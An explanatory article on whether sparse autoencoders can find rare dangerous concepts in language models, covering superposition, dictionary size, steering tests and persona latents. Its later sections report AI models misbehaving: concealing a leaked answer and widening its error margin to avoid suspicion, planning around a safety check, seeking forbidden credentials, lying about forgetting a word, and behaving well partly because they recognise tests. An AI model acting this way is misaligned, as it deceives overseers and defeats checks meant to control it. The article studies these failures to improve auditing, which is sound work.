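# Do neural networks represent rare but dangerous concepts too sparsely for audits to find them?

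## What it means for a network to represent a concept sparsely

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a neural network has learned by examining the numbers inside it. Inspectors would like to use it to audit language models before release, which means looking inside them for dangerous knowledge, hidden goals or a habit of deceiving people. Some of the concepts an audit looks for may appear in only a tiny share of the text a model processes. Whether the inspectors' tools would find such a concept depends on how networks store concepts and on what the tools search for.

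### Features as directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called its activations. In many layers, each number is the output of one neuron. Checking what activates each neuron usually doesn't reveal a single concept, because the same neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

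Researchers treat a network's activations as an arrow in a space with one dimension per activation, and look for meaningful directions in it. A feature is a direction (or a small subspace) that represents something, and when several features are active at once, their arrows add up. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They added an image network's activations for an elephant to its activations for a pink ball, and the sum was close to its activations for an elephant and a pink ball together. A concept is something a person can name and recognise in text or behaviour, such as deception. Researchers disagree about whether every concept has its own feature.

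A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed small networks doing this. In its simplest case, a network is trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover all five values. When every feature was always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it kept four, arranged as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent from 90%, it kept all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

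The arithmetic of the pentagon shows what the network gains and what it pays. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, and the overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them: 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the rest. Reading each feature off along its own direction gives these values:

| Feature | Reading when only feature 1 is present | Reading when features 1 and 3 are present |
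|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

When only one feature is present, such as feature 1, the network can recover it easily. It subtracts about 0.31 from every reading and then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This leaves only feature 1's reading, somewhat weakened. When features 1 and 3 are both present, feature 2 has the strongest reading even though it is absent. If each feature appears independently on 10% of inputs, two or more appear together on about 8% of inputs, and keeping five features is worth the occasional error. Superposition works because features are rare, and it would be useless here if all five were always present.

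In these experiments, a feature's "importance" means only the weight given to its error in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Representing an important feature therefore lowers the loss a lot. A concept that matters a great deal to an auditor can still have almost no effect on the loss.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An auditor has the activations but no list of the features that produced them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to recover such a list. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model that the AI company Anthropic had released in March 2024. Their design has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of numbers, one for each unit of the SAE:

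$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

These units are latents. Latent $i$ fires when $x$ matches its pattern $w_i$ well enough to get past the threshold that the bias $b_i$ sets. The decoder then tries to rebuild $x$ by adding up one direction $d_i$ for every latent that fired, plus a constant:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise the average, over many tokens, of

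$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises activity, which pushes the SAE towards using few latents to explain each activation vector, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. Multiplying by the length of $d_i$ stops the SAE from evading the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to match. Nobody supplies a list of concepts. Newer versions keep the decoder but enforce sparsity differently. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents on each token, and JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each latent.

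Engineers choose the number of latents, called the dictionary size, in advance. Templeton and colleagues used about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million. In each case, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The researchers counted a latent as dead if it didn't fire in a sample of ten million tokens. By that test, 2% of the smallest dictionary was dead, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, which leaves roughly 12 million live latents in the largest. Better training methods leave fewer dead latents. Shi and colleagues report a dead share of 7% in a 16-million-latent dictionary for OpenAI's GPT-4. The test can also misclassify latents for rare concepts. A latent that fires once in a hundred million tokens would not fire in about nine in ten such samples, so it would usually be counted as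 dead even if it worked as intended.

A newly trained dictionary is a list of unlabeled directions. To label a latent, researchers collect the texts on which it fires and look for what those texts have in common. When there are too many latents to label by hand, a language model writes the descriptions, and another model tests each one by using it to predict where the latent will fire in new text. Templeton and colleagues used this approach to label one latent as representing the Golden Gate Bridge and others as representing deception, power-seeking or the making of bioweapons. The label is a guess about the latent, and the latent is itself an estimate that may not match a feature the model uses.

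### Three meanings of "sparse"

Arguments about rare concepts easily go wrong because "sparse" can mean that a concept is active on few inputs, that few units represent it, or that it takes up little of the network's capacity.

Neuroscientists have names for two of these. Lifetime sparseness is how seldom one unit is active across many inputs, and population sparseness is how few units are active on one input. A study of artificial visual stimuli, *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis*, measures both with a single formula:

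$$S = \frac{1 - \left(\sum_i r_i/n\right)^2 \big/ \sum_i \left(r_i^2/n\right)}{1 - 1/n}$$

For lifetime sparseness, $r_i$ is one unit's response to the $i$-th of $n$ stimuli, and for population sparseness, it is the response of the $i$-th of $n$ units to one stimulus. Either way, $S$ is 0 when all responses are equal and 1 when only one is nonzero. The remaining meaning comes from the theory of superposition, where a feature's capacity is the fraction of one dimension that the network gives it. A feature whose direction overlaps no other has a capacity of 1, each feature in an opposite pair has 1/2, and each feature at a corner of the pentagon has 2/5.

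How often a feature is active, how many neurons carry it, and how much of a dimension it gets can vary separately. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and one of its features represents deception. The feature might be active on only one token in a million, yet be spread across all 1,000 neurons and have a full dimension to itself because its direction overlaps no other feature. If the model's training text were mostly spy novels, the feature might instead be active on a fifth of all tokens and still have a full dimension, but be carried by a single neuron that does nothing else. In a third case, the feature is just as common and is spread across all the neurons, but it shares a plane with four others arranged as a pentagon, so it gets only two fifths of a dimension. If the five features never occur together, the overlap does little harm, however common each of them is.

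Sparsity also depends on which units one counts. The Golden Gate Bridge latent is a single unit of its dictionary, but its direction can involve many of the model's neurons. Across a whole dictionary, the fraction of latents active on an average token equals the fraction of tokens on which the average latent is active. If fewer than 300 of 34 million latents are active on an average token, then the average latent is active on fewer than one token in 100,000. Individual latents can differ greatly from that average. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, some of which track how far along a sentence the current token is. When they erased the directions of these latents from the activations and trained a new SAE, hardly any such latents came back, so the frequent activity seems to come from the model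 rather than from SAE training.

### Three ways to look for a concept

Browsing a dictionary means training an SAE, labelling its latents, and then searching the labels or checking which latents fire on suspicious inputs. The auditor does not need to know in advance what to look for, but can only find concepts for which the SAE learned a latent and that have a label someone would recognise.

To build a linear probe, an auditor names a concept, collects examples with and without it, and fits a simple classifier that predicts the label from a weighted sum of the activations. Since the probe works on the activations directly, it can use information that an SAE discards. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared such probes with probes built on SAE latents on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline ran on a front page. For each task,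 they tried several methods and kept whichever did best on validation data. Adding SAE probes to the options changed the choice on only 14 tasks and slightly lowered average performance. SAE probes also gave no overall advantage when training data was scarce or classes were imbalanced, though even the most imbalanced tests had 5% positive examples, far more than an auditor of rare behaviour could expect.

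Probes can also miss concepts. Someone has to think of the concept, find examples of it, and choose a layer. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), intentional deception often forms only in the middle-to-late layers, and a linear probe may fail where deception is entangled with syntax or with safety training. A probe can also score low when the feature is present. Shi and colleagues work through the case of two features that point in opposite directions along one line, each present independently with probability $p$. A linear readout captures at most half the variance of each feature, however rare they are, while a readout with a ReLU captures a share of $1 - p/(1-p)$, which is 99% when $p$ is 1%. A high score doesn't show that the model uses the information, since probes can read many properties of the input from untrained networks with random weights.

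The third way is to give the model tasks and watch what it does, without looking inside it. This requires no theory of features, but it reveals a concept only when a test happens to bring it out. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A model with a latent for deception may never deceive anyone, and a model may plainly deceive its testers even though no latent in its dictionary is labeled as deception. Failure with one method is therefore only weak evidence that the other two will fail.

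### Sensitivity and specificity

Two numbers describe how good a detector is, whether it is a latent or a probe. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, defines sensitivity as the likelihood that the detector fires when the concept is present, and specificity as the likelihood that the concept is present when the detector fires. In medicine, "specificity" instead means the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears. The interpretability version depends heavily on how common the concept is. If 100 of a million texts are deceptive, a detector that flags 90% of the deceptive ones and 1% of the others raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so its specificity in this sense is below 1%.

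Latents are usually labelled by examining the texts on which they fire. This tests specificity, which is how reliably the concept is present when the latent fires, but not sensitivity, which is how reliably the latent fires when the concept is present. To measure sensitivity, Anthropic's researchers had a language model rate 160,000 snippets of text for their relevance to the labels of four latents from Claude 3 Sonnet. The latents for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions mostly did not fire on the snippets with the highest ratings. For example, one passage about what stops nerve fibres growing back in the central nervous system scored ten out of ten for relevance to brain science, but the brain-science latent did not fire anywhere in it. The researchers could not measure sensitivity for the fourth latent, which represents the Golden Gate Bridge, because too few of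 the snippets mentioned the bridge.

The results of a later test look much more favourable. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) used a language model to write new texts resembling those that activate a given latent, then checked whether the latent fired on them too. Of 1,347 latents with clear interpretations in a million-latent dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, only 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts. The two results are compatible because they measure sensitivity to different things. A latent can respond reliably to the narrow kind of text that activates it and still miss most of what its label covers, and an auditor who searches a dictionary for "deception" is relying on the label. Tian and colleagues also left out rare latents, since they tested only those for which they could collect 15 activating texts in a sample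 of two million tokens.

### Three views of dangerous concepts

One view is that many features are too rare to have a latent in any dictionary of practical size, and that the concepts auditors most want to find may be among them. An auditor browsing the dictionary would then find no latent for such a concept, whether or not the model had it.

Another view is that people write about lying, manipulation and weapons so often that a large dictionary will already contain latents for them. The difficulty would then be identifying the right latents and understanding what their activity means.

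The remaining view is that a network may represent a concept such as deception with many narrower features, or with a region of several dimensions, rather than with a single feature. Searching for a single deception latent would then fail at any dictionary size.

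## The view that rare concepts are beyond the reach of dictionaries

The best-known statement of this view is "The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?", a July 2024 note by Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah in the company's *Circuits Updates*. Two months earlier, Anthropic had released a study of Claude 3 Sonnet in which the largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents (Olah's note gives 13 million). Olah thought that even this dictionary captured only a small part of what the model represents, and that most of the rest might be too rare to find.

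### The dark matter argument

Olah noted that the largest dictionary had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but that Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city. Each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks. If each of these has its own feature, the model has at least a hundred times as many features for San Francisco as the dictionary had found, and each is correspondingly rarer in text. Olah took this as a sign that the model as a whole also has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary. The same reasoning applies to people. Claude could say who Olah was, but Anthropic was a long way from finding a latent for him.

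Memorisation may be another source of rare features. Language models can recite some passages word for word, and a network might do this with features that are active only during one passage. There could be an enormous number of these. Olah considered it possible that the vast majority of a network's features are extremely rare, though he granted that such features matter less to the network because they are seldom active.

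Astronomers first used "dark matter" for matter they could detect only through its influence. Here, the coffee-shop feature would be the unseen matter, and Claude's answer about a coffee shop would be its visible influence. (*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* uses the term differently, for the part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct.) Early versions of dictionary learning, the family of methods to which SAEs belong, found only the most common and important features. Better versions find less prominent ones, but many features may remain undiscovered. Olah left open whether researchers could make dictionary learning orders of magnitude more efficient. If they can't, features below some level of rarity may be effectively impossible to find.

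### The experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet

Besides the coffee-shop anecdote, the study of Claude 3 Sonnet included a systematic test of which concepts had their own latent. To look for Richard Feynman, for example, Templeton and colleagues gave the model the words "The physicist Richard Feynman" and noted the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then described what each latent fires on, and a human rater judged whether any of the five descriptions gave the concept, or some part of it, as the main thing the latent responds to. A description that mentioned Feynman only as one example of a mid-20th-century physicist failed, while one that said "especially Richard Feynman" barely passed.

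In this test on London's boroughs, the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. Yet the model could list every borough when asked and name tens of streets in many of them.

The researchers tested what determines whether a concept gets a latent, using 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose both common and rare concepts with one-word names that have few other meanings. They then estimated how often each concept occurs by searching text similar to the SAE's training data for its name with a space on either side. This measure is crude because it counts the verb "lead" as the metal and misses any name followed by a comma.

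Even so, the pattern was clear. Elements that people mention often almost always had a latent, and elements that they mention rarely or never did not. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. In each dictionary, there was a rough threshold frequency above which a concept was more likely than not to have its own latent, and this threshold was similar across the four categories. It was always slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, which works out as follows:

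| Latents in the dictionary | Share dead | Live latents | One divided by live latents, as mentions per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.03 million | 970 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 370 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | 85 |

For the largest dictionary, the threshold is therefore close to one mention in 12 million tokens. At about three quarters of a word per token, that is one mention in roughly 90 novels.

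The three dictionaries also followed a common curve. Let $f$ be the share of tokens at which a concept appears and $N$ the number of live latents. The chance that the concept has its own latent depends, approximately, only on the product of the two:

$$P(\text{own latent}) \approx g(\log fN)$$

Here $g$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes one half where $fN$ is slightly below 1. Doubling the number of live latents has the same effect as doubling how often the concept comes up.

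If a concept appears once in a billion tokens, $fN$ reaches 1 only when the dictionary has a billion live latents, about 85 times as many as the largest dictionary had. If 65% of the latents were again dead, the dictionary would need nearly 3 billion in total, and the chance of finding any one such concept would still be only slightly better than even.

The computing needed to train a dictionary would grow much faster than the dictionary itself. Templeton and colleagues reasoned that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn a feature, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. Computing is proportional to the number of latents times the amount of training data, so increasing both by a factor of 85 would take about 7,000 times as much computing. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. They expected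 that finding them in every layer with existing methods would take much more computing than training the model itself.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, but this was a belief he had not measured. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features there were and did not know how they would tell if they had found them all.

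The figure of a billion latents is also a long extrapolation. The three dictionaries cover only an elevenfold range of live latents, and the estimate is 85 times the top of that range. The count of live latents is least reliable for the largest dictionary. A latent that fires once in 11.7 million tokens has about a 43% chance of not firing during the ten-million-token test for dead latents, so the largest dictionary may have had more than 12 million live latents. This is hardly a problem for the two smaller dictionaries, whose thresholds are much higher.

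### What a missing latent means

A missing latent supports Olah's argument only if the model has a feature that the dictionary failed to capture. But Templeton and colleagues pointed out that several latents together may identify a concept that has no latent of its own. A latent for large cities that aren't capitals and a latent for places in New York State would together specify New York City. The model could likewise represent a coffee shop by combining features for its street, its name and the coffee trade. If so, there may be far fewer extra features than Olah inferred, or none.

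The London test can't settle whether the model has a feature for every borough. The model's answers show that it has information about each one, but not how it stores that information. An auditor who searched the labels for a missing borough would find nothing whether or not the model had a feature for it, but a larger dictionary is an obvious remedy only if that feature exists.

It is also unclear whether an SAE misses a concept because the concept was rare in the model's training text or because it was rare in the SAE's. Templeton and colleagues used very similar mixtures of text for both, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. If the model's training text is the cause, the model may never have formed a feature for the concept, in which case retraining the SAE would be pointless. If the cause is the SAE's training text, the model may already have the feature, and an auditor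 could find it by training the SAE on more examples of the concept.

### Why dangerous concepts might be among the rare ones

In September 2024, Anthropic's researchers reported an experiment that helps to separate these explanations. They searched the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary for latents specific to bioweapons and found few. The most relevant ones concerned resources for making things such as bombs and recreational drugs. The researchers then added synthetic text about bioweapons to the SAE's training data. This time, the most important latent for predicting harmful biology prompts fired on discussions of modifying pathogens, for instance to make a virus better at evading defences. Another important latent concerned the dispersal of viral particles.

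The gain came from changing the SAE's training data, so at least some of the latents had been missing because of that data. The evidence is only a few examples, though, and an SAE trained on extra bioweapons text may learn latents that describe that text well without matching features the model uses.

The experiment also illustrates one reason to expect dangerous concepts to be rare. People often write about weapons, but an auditor assessing a model's dangerous knowledge needs to know about particular techniques, such as a method for altering a pathogen. Far fewer texts discuss those, much as far fewer texts mention a particular coffee shop in San Francisco than mention the city.

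A second reason is that SAE training minimises average error. A latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens can reduce the error on only about one token in a billion, however dangerous the concept is. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) argued on these grounds that ordinary training often overlooks rare features that may represent risks or safety violations. They repeated the estimate of a billion latents and proposed finding such features with less computation by using specialised SAEs, trained further on text about a chosen subject.

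Concepts that concern the model's own conduct might be rarer still. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries were trained on ordinary text, without any conversations in the format used between Claude and its users. That text would have included many stories about people lying to each other but no examples of Claude lying to a user. This may not matter if the model uses the same feature for both, and Templeton and colleagues found latents learned from ordinary text that also fired in conversations with Claude. But if the model represents its own deception separately, an SAE trained on ordinary text would have had almost no examples to learn it from. A model with a hidden goal might also act on it only in unusual circumstances, so examples would be scarce even in a large collection of its conversations.

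These are reasons to suspect that dangerous concepts lie below the threshold, but they are not measurements. The experiment that established the threshold used elements, cities, animals and foods because each has an unambiguous one-word name that researchers can count. Deception is harder to count because people can describe a lie without using the word "lie", or use the word when nobody is lying. Researchers therefore can't place deception on the curve just by searching for a word, and the curve may have a different shape for abstract concepts.

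Even a concept that is common enough may not get a latent. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online review of the study, reports that only 7 of 22 safety-related latents from the smallest dictionary had a related latent in the largest. If frequency alone decided which concepts get latents, the larger dictionary should have kept nearly all of them. The reviewer suspected that the random seed used in training may affect which features an SAE finds. The count was one person's informal tally, and some of the missing latents may have split into narrower ones that were hard to recognise. Still, it suggests that an auditor could fail to find a dangerous concept even when its frequency is well above the threshold.

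### Evidence since 2024

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on another language model. Templeton and colleagues reposted their paper in May 2026 without a new test. The rule that the threshold lies near one divided by the number of live latents still rests on results from one layer of one model from early 2024. Later studies offer some support for the looser claim that SAEs have trouble learning rare concepts.

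In one example from images, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched SAE latents to attributes that people had labelled in photographs, including photographs of birds. None of the four images that the method retrieved for "purple underparts" showed a bird with that attribute. The paper attributes this to the data having too few such birds for the SAE to learn a dedicated latent. That is plausible, but it is an interpretation of a single failure.

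In the same paper, matching scores rose steadily as the dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 latents, even when the SAE was untrained. A larger dictionary has more latents that could match a concept by accident, so it can seem to cover more concepts without having learned any. This was less of a problem in the Claude experiment because a person judged written descriptions of five latents instead of taking the best score from the whole dictionary. A repeat of the experiment could include an untrained dictionary to check for accidental matches.

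*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) is also relevant to the claim that finding more features takes more data. It compares SAEs trained on between 5 million and 500 million tokens, with dictionary size fixed within each comparison, and reports how many latents had a close counterpart in the SAE trained on the full 500 million. For one SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, the share was 2% with 5 million tokens and 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction often came close to the full-data result with far less data, so an SAE can reconstruct activations well long before its individual latents have settled. An auditor therefore can't take good reconstruction as evidence that a particular rare concept has a latent. However, the comparison doesn't show whether the rare latents settled last, as the threshold would predict.

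In *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, latents in wider dictionaries fire less often. This is weaker evidence than it seems that they represent rarer concepts, because the SAEs allow exactly 50 active latents per token. The average latent in a dictionary of $N$ latents is therefore active on a fraction $50/N$ of tokens, so doubling the dictionary halves that average whatever the new latents represent.

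Researchers have also begun to try methods that don't need a latent for every concept. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that describes activations in ordinary language. A sentence can name a particular coffee shop without a dedicated latent, so the number of live latents would no longer limit which concepts can be described. However, a system that learns to write such descriptions could still do better on concepts that are common in its training data.

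## The view that dangerous concepts are common enough to be found

Lying is a common subject in writing, unlike the coffee shops in Olah's argument, which hardly anyone writes about. Novels, news reports and court judgments are full of people who deceive, keep secrets and manipulate one another. A language model has to track what these people are doing to predict the next word well, so even a model that never deceived anyone would need to represent deception well.

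On this view, a dictionary's chance of having a latent for deception depends on how often the concept comes up in text, and hardly at all on how often the model itself deceives. A concept that came up only once per novel would appear seven or eight times in a million tokens, nearly eight times the threshold for the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, and deception comes up more than once in most novels. The threshold may be different for abstract concepts, but it would have to be much higher to exclude deception.

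Templeton and colleagues made a similar argument after finding latents for dangerous concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet. They weren't surprised, since the model's training data surely included many stories about betrayal, flatterers and killer robots. They also saw some reason to hope that such latents would respond to real instances as well as stories. Their latent for security vulnerabilities fired both on general discussion of vulnerabilities and on code that contained one. If other latents behave similarly, an SAE trained on plenty of discussion of a danger could detect a real instance even if its training data contained none.

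### Safety-related latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

The researchers searched mainly by prompting the model with a text that involved a concept and checking which latents fired. They often discarded latents that also fired on a contrasting text. In the smallest dictionary, with about 1 million latents, they found latents for secrecy, internal conflict, betrayal and villains' plots to take over the world. In the largest, with about 34 million, they found latents for manipulation, people tricking others, biding one's time while hiding one's strength, and biological weapons.

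The largest dictionary also had a latent for treacherous turns. In AI safety, a treacherous turn is when an AI system behaves well only until it is powerful enough not to. The texts that activate this latent most are about more ordinary betrayals, such as a company that fills its website with adverts once it dominates the market. That fits the view well, because the SAE could learn the latent without any examples of treacherous AI.

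An appendix to the study lists a latent for biological weapons in the smallest dictionary too, so finding a latent in the largest one doesn't show that the concept needed a dictionary of that size. The lists give only examples, so a concept's absence from them is weak evidence that a dictionary has no latent for it.

The latents that did turn up are easy to overinterpret. When the researchers asked Claude questions about itself, such as how it was doing, the most active latents included one for people who give a cheerful but insincere answer and one for AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. Neither shows that Claude was hiding something or had hostile goals. The researchers pointed out that a model might use a latent for harmful AI while explaining that its developers trained it to be harmless. They also warned that knowing about lies is not the same as lying, and the same caution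 applies to every latent on the list.

### Steering tests

A latent could fire reliably on stories about secrecy and still not affect what the model does. To test for influence, Templeton and colleagues clamped individual latents, holding each at a fixed value. At every token, they split the activations into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error, changed one latent's contribution to the reconstruction, added the error back, and ran the rest of the model as usual. The settings below are multiples of each latent's highest activity on the SAE's training data.

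| Latent | Dictionary | Setting | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 1 million | 5 | Planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user |
| Internal conflict | 1 million | 2 | Admitted that it could not forget a word |
| Sycophantic praise | 1 million | 5 | Lavishly praised a user for inventing an old saying |
| Unsafe code | 1 million | 5 | Wrote code with a security flaw |
| Scam emails | 34 million | 10 | Wrote a scam email that it normally refused to write |

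The internal-conflict result came from a case study of dishonesty in which the researchers asked Claude to forget a word. A language model can't do this on request, but Claude claimed it had. The researchers looked at the latents active just before that answer and noticed the one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they clamped it to twice its usual maximum, Claude repeated the word and explained that it could not forget anything. Clamping a latent for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

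Browsing a dictionary can turn up a relevant latent without anyone having to guess its subject beforehand, as happened here with internal conflict. But an auditor who had searched the labels for "deception" would have missed that latent.

The dictionary also helped when examples were scarce. For seven latents, the researchers tried a simpler method. They took the model's activations on one or two texts about the latent's concept and subtracted its activations on one or two contrasting texts. The resulting directions worked about as well as the latents for two concepts and failed for the other five, including secrecy. The comparison favours the latents, because the researchers chose only ones that had already steered the model successfully. An auditor with hundreds of examples might do just as well without a dictionary.

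Most of these settings push a latent far beyond its normal range, so the results show that a direction can produce a behaviour, but not whether it does so in ordinary use. Latents may also match concepts by chance. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs whose core parts had random, frozen values still contained latents that predicted labelled concepts well. A standard test of targeted edits to the model's answers also failed to separate learned latents from random directions. A convincing steering test therefore needs to compare a latent with others, as some of the later studies do.

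### Persona latents

Better evidence would come from a model that misbehaves without anyone clamping its latents. Researchers had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., OpenAI, 2025) looked for the cause with an SAE of 2.1 million latents, trained on part of GPT-4o's original training text before the harmful fine-tuning.

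They compared each latent's activity on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning the model on bad advice or insecure code. They steered the model with the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most, and kept the ten that controlled the misbehaviour best. The strongest was a "toxic persona" latent, which in ordinary text fires mostly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and steering away from it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. The change in this latent's activity was enough to separate every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

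The latent also gave an earlier warning than behavioural tests. Its activity had already risen substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, while the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The models misbehaved only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that this audit was relatively easy. They already knew about the misbehaviour, had questions that brought it out, and could compare the model before and after brief training. To see how much the questions had helped, they repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent and three latents for sarcasm were still among the top 100, a short enough list for a person to read. But an auditor who didn't know what was wrong with the model might well have passed over a latent for sarcasm in fiction. The researchers did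 not know how well they could identify the important latents without the test questions.

Much smaller dictionaries contain similar latents. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four open models using public SAEs with 131,000 to 262,000 latents. The researchers used labels to choose 126 latents that had become more active after fine-tuning on subtly harmful answers to medical, legal or security questions. Steering with 25 of them produced broad misbehaviour. One, in Google's Gemma 3 27B, led to misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. In three of the models, the researchers also steered with 50 latents drawn at random from those whose activity had changed most. These almost never had the same effect, so strong steering alone isn't enough to produce it.

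Vetter and colleagues then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated 23 of the harmful latents. The top documents were descriptions of villains from fan sites, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. On this view, the latents should come from text of this sort, though the study doesn't show that they did, and the documents came from a public collection that stands in for the models' undisclosed training data. How often a latent was active had no clear relation to how much misbehaviour it could cause (correlation 0.17, not statistically significant). That counts against the idea that the most dangerous latents are also the rarest, at least among latents that a dictionary has found.

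### Recognising a model's own deception

The case is strong for general concepts such as deception, secrecy and villainy, which are common in text. An auditor often needs to detect something more specific, such as the model deceiving the user it is talking to. The argument applies there only if the model uses the same feature for its own lies as for lies in stories.

There is good evidence that it sometimes does. A secrecy latent learned from ordinary text made Claude 3 Sonnet plan a lie of its own, and the toxic persona latent became more active in models that were themselves behaving badly. The most direct evidence comes from the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic reported what latents did during real misbehaviour by early versions of the model. (A system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model.)

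In one case, the model had been told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task, but it came across the answer through an overly broad search. It then submitted the leaked number without disclosing how it had found it, and widened the margin of error so that the result wouldn't look suspicious. Latents for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active while it did this. No worrying latent had been active when it wrote the search, which suggests that the search was an honest mistake. In another case, the model planned a way around a safety check, and latents for evasion and secrecy were active even though its text didn't mention either.

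These examples show that general latents can respond to a model's own conduct. They don't show how often the latents miss it, because Anthropic selected the cases from a much larger set and did not report the number of misses. In both of the cover-ups Anthropic examined closely, the model's own words also revealed the deception. The model described one plan as "sneaky" and reasoned openly about how precise its answer could look. A deception that left no trace in the model's written reasoning would be a harder test.

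Because real and fictional deception share a latent, an SAE can learn about deception from fiction, but the latent also fires on fiction. Anthropic's monitoring flagged a transcript when a latent's peak activity was in the top 1% of a reference set. The researchers then had to remove groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing a story that involved it. If real deception is rare, nearly all the remaining alarms could still be false. The latent narrows the search, but auditors need other evidence to establish who is deceiving whom.

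Even when a latent responds to the model's own action, its meaning can be unclear. In the safety check case, another of Anthropic's tools, which translates activations into sentences, suggested that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the latents tracked the act of getting around a check rather than a belief that doing so was wrong. In a transcript where the model had searched for login credentials it wasn't supposed to have, steering it by strengthening a latent for unsafe code unexpectedly made it more likely to stop and refuse. High activity in such a latent might therefore mean the model is about to do something dangerous or about to refuse.

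A model's awareness of being tested raises the same problem because it also concerns the model's own situation. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) compared an early version of the model with the final one on scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving. The latents whose activity grew most included ones for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text. These are general concepts, and the model seems to have applied them to its own circumstances.

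The final model misbehaved in none of 100 such scenarios. When the researchers suppressed latents and other directions related to test awareness one at a time, the misbehaviour rate rose to as much as 8–9% for some and stayed at zero for many. Suppressing ten random latents produced no misbehaviour. This suggests that some of the model's good behaviour depended on its treating the scenarios as unreal. However, in an earlier version of the model, the test-awareness latents were only slightly better than chance at predicting which responses would be misaligned, among those that didn't mention a test.

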